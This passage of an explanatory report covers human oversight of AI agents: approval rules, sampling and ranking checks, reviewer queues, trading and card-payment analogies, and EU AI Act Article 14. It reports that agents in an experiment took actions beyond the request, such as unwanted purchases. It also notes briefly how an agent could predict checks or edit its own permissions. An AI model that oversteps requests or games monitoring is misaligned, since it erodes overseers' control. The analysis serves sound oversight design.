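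It isn't clear why people who wrote rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the danger. Part of the gap may exist because the strictest people chose "never" and so saw fewer prompts, but that can't explain all of it. Even counting the actions that "never" rules blocked, 60% of the actions that went beyond the request were carried out, compared with 40% under case-by-case approval. People who wrote rules also felt about as much in control as everyone else.

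The experiment is therefore strong evidence against asking ordinary users to write broad rules, but weaker evidence against advance approval. "Allow" or "never" rules decided the outcome of 46 actions that went beyond the request, and blocked 31 of them (67%). That rate isn't fairly comparable with the other groups' rates, because people chose when to make a firm rule. The setting was also artificial, with one scripted day and no real money or data at stake.

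### Whether better rules would help

A better default would have blocked more of the overreach. Both of the private-data actions in the experiment went beyond the request, so setting private data to "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Only 10 of the 35 people chose that setting. If the software had set it for everyone and nothing else had changed, the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 39.6% to 54.3%. But the designer would have had to know that the day's tasks needed no private data, and a person who wanted help with a budget would need a different default.

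The other three categories mixed wanted and unwanted actions, so they needed narrower rules. An expert could probably have improved the rule on messages by allowing messages to people the user had named and forbidding public posts. A rule on spending is harder to write. The unwanted purchases, $12 of travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, both cost less than the $35 airport ride the assistant was supposed to book, so any price limit that permitted the ride would also have permitted them. An expert would have to write a rule about the purpose of each purchase, which brings back the problem of judging intent.

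Yan suggests that software could draft narrower rules from what people do. If someone keeps approving messages to one colleague, the software could offer to allow messages to that colleague and keep asking about new recipients. This would need some care, since if a person approves out of habit, the software would turn that habit into a permanent rule. Yan also suggests showing people examples of what a rule would cover before they choose it.

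Even a well-written rule depends on software putting each action in the right class. Yan also built a tool, not used in the experiment, that had a language model sort other programs' functions into categories based on their descriptions. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the tool failed to block 14% of the functions in a forbidden category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Classes such as "anything that publishes information" have this problem, unlike "payments over €500".

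No one has repeated the experiment with expert-written rules. Experts would probably do better, because they would use "ask" less and could test their rules against past actions. But professionals also get limits wrong, as the history of automated trading shows.

### Limits at machine speed

Stock markets had to solve a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted Rule 15c3-5, explains why. Trading programs could place over 1,000 orders a second. If one malfunctioned and went unnoticed for two minutes, it could place 120,000 orders. At 300 shares per order and $20 per share, those orders would be worth $720 million. Checking every order by hand, at two minutes each, would require 120,000 reviewers working at once.

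The rule requires brokers to set limits beforehand and have software apply them before each order reaches the market. According to the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the controls must reject orders that:

- would take a customer or the broker past a total credit or capital limit
- exceed sensible limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period
- appear to be duplicates
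- involve securities that the customer or broker may not trade

Surveillance staff must still receive reports of trades immediately, and the broker must review the controls at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them. With limited exceptions, the broker must also have exclusive control of the limits, so that customers can't raise them. Similarly, an agent must not be able to edit its own permissions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* includes in its list of faults to test for a settings page that accepts the agent's own credentials.

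The rule did not prevent a disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012, about a year after brokers had to start complying. According to the SEC (2013), a faulty update stopped Knight's software from tracking which orders it had already filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. Knight eventually lost over $460 million. It later paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

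Knight had financial limits, but the account that received the trades wasn't connected to the automated controls on the firm's total exposure. Nothing compared the orders leaving the system with the orders that had come in. In its reviews, Knight had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the trading software failed. Before the market opened, the system had also sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them.

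A company that limits each agent separately could make the same mistake as Knight. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has also found firms whose credit and capital limits were unreasonable, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*.

Trading is also an easier case than most agent work, because an order is just a few numbers and a name, whereas a shell command can do almost anything a computer can. Amounts of money can also be totalled, so a limit on the total caps the loss even from an unforeseen fault. Under the supplier rule, the company can't lose more than €20,000 a day, whatever goes wrong with the agents, provided the limit itself works. The company could also cap the number of emails its agents send or files they delete in an hour, but a cap does little when a single action can do all the damage, such as sending an email that contains a password.

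## Dividing limited checking capacity among kinds of action

A company can combine all of these methods. It might hold bank transfers until a person approves them, review customer emails after they go out, and check only a sample of edits to internal files. The same ten reviewers do all of this checking and have 600 minutes an hour between them, so the company has to decide which actions to spend that time on.

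### Ranking actions by harm averted per minute

Suppose the company sorts its actions into kinds. For each kind i, Nᵢ is the number of actions an hour, Tᵢ is the time one check takes and fᵢ is the sampling rate. The reviewers can keep up only if

**sum of Nᵢ × fᵢ × Tᵢ ≤ c**

Within that limit, the company wants the sampling rates that leave the least expected harm. Let bᵢ be the harm that one check averts on average:

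**bᵢ = chance the action is harmful × chance the reviewer recognises it × harm the verdict can still prevent**

The total harm averted is the sum of Nᵢ × fᵢ × bᵢ over all kinds of action. If harms are independent and the time per check is fixed, reviewers should start with the kind that has the highest bᵢ ÷ Tᵢ, which is the harm averted per minute of checking. They should check every action of that kind, then move on to the kind with the next-highest ratio, and continue until their time runs out.

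Suppose reviewers spend a minute on actions where checking averts €1 of harm, and leave unchecked other actions where that minute would avert €5. Moving the minute to those other actions averts €4 more. The company can keep making such moves until it reaches the ranked plan, so no other plan averts more harm. Under the ranked plan, reviewers check all or none of each kind of action, except for at most one kind, which they sample.

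The table applies this to the running example. It assumes that 1% of each kind of action is harmful, that reviewers recognise 90% of harmful actions, and that a verdict prevents €50,000 of harm from an irreversible action, €1,000 from an outward-facing one and €50 from a routine one. These amounts are invented.

| Kind of action | Actions an hour | Minutes per check | Harm averted per check | Harm averted per minute |
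|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 10 | 10 | €450 | €45 |
| Outward-facing but correctable | 90 | 2 | €9 | €4.50 |
| Routine | 900 | 2 | €0.45 | €0.23 |

The ten irreversible actions get blocking checks, which take 100 minutes in total. The 90 outward-facing actions get later checks, which take 180 minutes in total. That leaves 320 minutes, enough to check 160 of the 900 routine actions, or about 18%.

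This plan averts about €5,400 of harm an hour. Checking 29% of each kind of action would take the same time and avert about €1,650. The agents lose only about 3% of their time, because only the irreversible actions wait for a check. Those checks take 100 of the 3,000 minutes that 50 agents have in an hour.

### Where the ranking goes wrong

The ranking depends on harm rates that the company learns mostly from its own checks. If a kind of action ranks so low that nobody checks it, the company is unlikely to find out if the ranking is wrong. At the assumed values, an hour spent checking routine actions averts only €13.50 of harm, probably less than the reviewer's hourly wage. The better reason to check them is to learn whether they really are harmless.

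Harms also aren't always independent. If a single fault causes all nine of the harmful routine actions in an hour, catching one can stop the rest. An 18% sample would catch the first after about 42 minutes on average. Fixing the fault then, instead of at the end of an eight-hour day, would prevent about 66 more harmful actions. The first few checks on a kind of action can therefore prevent much more harm than later ones, which is a reason to spread some checks across every kind.

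An attacker who knows the plan will choose the action that does the most damage after allowing for the chance of getting caught. In the example, that is still an irreversible action. Reviewers miss 10% of harmful irreversible actions, so each attempt does €5,000 of harm on average, while an outward-facing action does only €1,000 even if nobody checks it. A second reviewer for every irreversible action would cut the €5,000 to €500 if the two reviewers' errors were independent. This would take another 100 minutes of reviewer time an hour and reduce the routine sample from 18% to 12%. Reviewers tend to miss the same things, so the real benefit would be smaller, but a second review would probably still be a better use of the time than the extra routine checks.

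The ranking is least useful for rare catastrophes. Suppose one kind of action takes 10 minutes to check and has a small chance of causing a €1 billion loss. If that chance is one in a million, checking averts €90 of expected harm a minute, which puts the action at the top of the list. If it is one in a billion, checking averts 9 cents a minute, which puts it at the bottom. To rule out a rate of one in a million, the reviewers would need about 3 million clean checks, or 50,000 hours of work by the whole team. Ranking by expected harm also treats a €1 billion loss as only 20,000 times as bad as a €50,000 one, even if it would bankrupt the company. For such actions, it is safer to require a blocking check every time or to bar agents from taking them.

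### Keeping reviewers free for blocking checks

The plan uses all 600 minutes, which leaves no slack. If every check joined a single queue, waits would grow without limit and routine checks would delay agents that need blocking checks.

The company could reserve some reviewers for blocking checks. The table shows the downside, assuming that requests arrive at random and that check times vary as in the earlier queueing examples.

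| Reviewers reserved | Mean wait for a blocking check | Idle time per hour | Routine actions checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 minutes | 20 minutes | 150 (17%) |
| 3 | 2.2 minutes | 80 minutes | 120 (13%) |
| 4 | 26 seconds | 140 minutes | 90 (10%) |

Reserving a third reviewer reduces routine checks by 30 an hour and cuts the agents' waiting time by about 205 minutes. Reserving a fourth reduces checks by another 30 but cuts waiting time by only about 18 more minutes, so three seems about right here.

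A more efficient method is to have all ten reviewers share one queue and move blocking requests to the front. One of the reviewers finishes a check about every 14 seconds, so a blocking request would rarely wait more than a minute. Nobody has to sit idle, because the routine checks can wait. However, every reviewer then has to be qualified to judge irreversible actions. Reserving reviewers makes more sense if only a few people have the authority to approve, for example, a large payment.

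### How card payments divide their checks

Chip cards have a similar problem. A shop's terminal can approve a payment offline, or it can go online and ask the bank that issued the card. EMVCo's *EMV 4.4 Book 3 Application Specification* (2022), part of the technical standard for these cards, describes three tests that help the terminal choose:

- **Floor limit.** The terminal flags any payment at or above a set amount. It may also keep a short log and add the card's previous payment to the current one, so that a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a purchase in two.
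- **Random selection.** The terminal picks some of the payments below the floor limit at random to go online. Above a lower threshold, the chance of selection rises with the amount.
- **Consecutive offline payments.** The terminal works out how many payments the card has made since it last went online. Past a lower limit, the next payment should go online. A terminal that can't connect may still approve payments until the card passes an upper limit, after which the bank may want it to refuse them.

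Suppose the floor limit is €50, the threshold is €20, and the chance of selection rises from 10% at the threshold to 40% at the floor limit. A €10 payment then has a 10% chance of going online, a €35 payment 25% and a €49 payment 39%. This makes it riskier for a thief to keep payments just under the floor limit. The card can also require a payment to go online, or decline it, when the terminal would have approved it.

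Like the reviewers' plan, the standard always flags the largest amounts and samples the rest, but it never relies on size alone. EMVCo explains that cards must go online periodically because some threats may be undetectable offline.

The limit on consecutive payments would also improve the company's plan. Each agent takes 18 routine actions an hour, and with an 18% random sample, about 3% of agents, or one or two of the 50, would have none of their routine actions checked in a given hour. The software could force a check after, say, 15 unchecked actions in a row, though an agent that can count its checks would then know when the next one is due.

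Card payments are also easier to protect than most agent actions. Their amounts can be capped, as with stock orders. Cardholders can also dispute payments, and they get statements that they have a good reason to read, while nobody may ever look at a wrong entry an agent made in a database.

### Slowing the agents down

The company can also reduce the number of actions. If it halves its agents' speed, checking the irreversible and outward-facing actions takes 140 minutes of reviewer time an hour instead of 280. The reviewers can then check 230 of the 450 routine actions, or 51%. The number of unchecked actions falls by 70%, from 740 an hour to 220. To check the same share at full speed, the company would need 20 reviewers.

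The commercial argument against slowing down is that the company loses 500 actions an hour. At the invented values, the harm that remains after checking falls from about €970 an hour to about €420, so slowing down pays only if the lost actions would have earned less than about €1.10 each. Most of the reduction comes from doing less work, since the harm per action falls only from 97 cents to 83 cents.

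Slowing only the most dangerous actions is a much better option. Each irreversible action takes reviewers 10 minutes to check and still carries €50 of expected harm afterwards, because they miss some of the harmful ones. Cutting these actions from ten an hour to five would avoid about €260 of harm an hour and reduce the output of the company's agents by only 0.5%. That is worthwhile unless an irreversible action earns the company more than about €52 on average.

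Competition makes any slowdown harder to sustain. A company pays the full cost of slowing its agents, but some of the harm it avoids would have fallen on other people, such as customers whose data an agent might leak. It may also lose business to rivals that don't slow down. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) warns that a bottleneck in oversight gives organisations a reason to oversee less. The paper's remedy is to suspend only the steps that depend on an action awaiting approval. This reduces how much work blocking checks hold up, but doesn't give reviewers any more time.

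### Testing whether the reviewers can cope

Each company has to find out how much its reviewers can handle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, lists signs that a team is near its limit. These include how long actions wait for review, how many approvals each reviewer gives in an hour, how long reviewers spend on each action and how often they overrule the agent. If reviewers spend less and less time on each action and almost never refuse one, they may be approving actions without reading them.

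None of these signs directly measures how many harmful actions the reviewers catch. The guidance recommends measuring this by planting known bad actions or replays of past near misses in the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. The planted actions must be unable to run, as in Anthropic's experiment.

Under the plan, the ten reviewers make 2,080 checks in an eight-hour day. If 1% of these were planted errors, the company would have about 200 results after ten days, enough to measure a catch rate of 90% to within about 4 percentage points. This would take about 1% of the reviewers' time. But only 80 of the daily checks are of irreversible actions, so the company would have to plant errors at a higher rate among those. Four a day would take 40 minutes to check and produce 200 results in ten weeks.

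Gradient Institute also suggests reviewing past cases again with enough time and resources, then comparing the results with what reviewers caught under their normal load. The gap shows how much they miss because of their workload. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of harmful irreversible actions when they have enough time but only 60% on a normal day. The harm they miss then rises from €500 an hour to €2,000. If spending 15 minutes per check instead of 10 would restore the higher rate, reviewers would have to give up 25 routine checks an hour, which together avert about €11 of harm. The simple ranking doesn't reveal this improvement because it treats the time per check as fixed.

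The guidance adds that reviewers need the power to stop an agent and roll back its work, because otherwise they can approve actions but not really intervene. It also recommends leaving some decisions entirely to people so that they keep the skills to judge the rest. Making those decisions takes up reviewing time too, but it should slow the loss of skill that makes checks take longer and become less reliable.

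### What European law requires

The law may prevent a company from choosing the cheapest plan. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises the article, overseers should be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its outputs correctly, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override an output, and halt the system, for example with a stop button.

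The duty covers only certain uses. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens job applications as high-risk, but they classify an agent that processes invoices as high-risk only if it also judges creditworthiness. Article 14 would probably not cover most of what the agents in the running example do.

The duties also don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported that the EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, explains that delays to technical standards and national enforcement bodies had made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

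Besanson uses the purchase order described earlier to show how a company could turn Article 14 into software:

1. The law requires effective human oversight.
2. The company interprets this to mean that a manager must decide on every large order.
3. A programmer writes an exact test, which is whether the agent is creating a purchase order worth €50,000 or more.
4. The rule states what happens next, which is the 600-second hold and the refusal if nobody answers.
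5. The software records each decision along with the rule that triggered it.

Most of these steps are mechanical, but step 2 requires interpretation. The Act doesn't set the €50,000 or the 600 seconds, so the company chooses them with its lawyers and the managers responsible. Besanson says the company should keep a record of who approved each figure and when. Purchasing isn't one of the Act's listed high-risk areas, so the example illustrates a method more than a legal duty.

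Both figures affect how much the reviewers can do. If lowering the threshold raised the number of held orders from 10 an hour to 30, and each took 10 minutes to judge, checking them would take up half of the ten reviewers' time. The 600-second limit would also be too short. If check times vary as in the earlier examples, 37% of orders would expire before the manager had finished, even if the manager started at once. The company could allow more time, since an order does no harm while it is held, but a supplier may not keep an offer open for long.

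People disagree about whether checking only some actions counts as "effective" oversight. Nannini and colleagues argue that Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action beforehand, except in biometric identification. The oversight it requires depends on the risk that remains after other safeguards. If an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, someone must be able to step in before it happens rather than only review it afterwards.

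The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) puts more weight on real-time oversight because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. But it also says that meaningful oversight must improve the system's decisions, not just be a formality, and advises organisations to give reviewers enough time. Ten people who approve 1,000 actions an hour would struggle to meet that standard.

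Two posts on a forum hosted by the European Commission, neither of which represents the Commission's view, take different approaches to oversight. *Article 14 at runtime* argues that companies must be able to show evidence of oversight for each action, since a model that did well in testing can still issue a disastrous command, but it rejects a review queue that flags every event. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* suggests that automated supervisors could do much of the monitoring and keep the evidence, as long as people can still intervene. The two positions are compatible, because software can record the rules it applied to each action even if a person reviews only some of the actions.

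The argument that Article 14 allows partial checking seems stronger, because the duty is to make oversight effective and proportionate to the risk. Partial checking is easy to defend for edits to internal files, but much harder for an agent that rejects job applicants, where an 18% sample would leave 82% of them with a decision no person had looked at. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing. A company that samples should therefore state openly which actions nobody checks, so that responsibility for them stays with the managers who chose the sampling rate.
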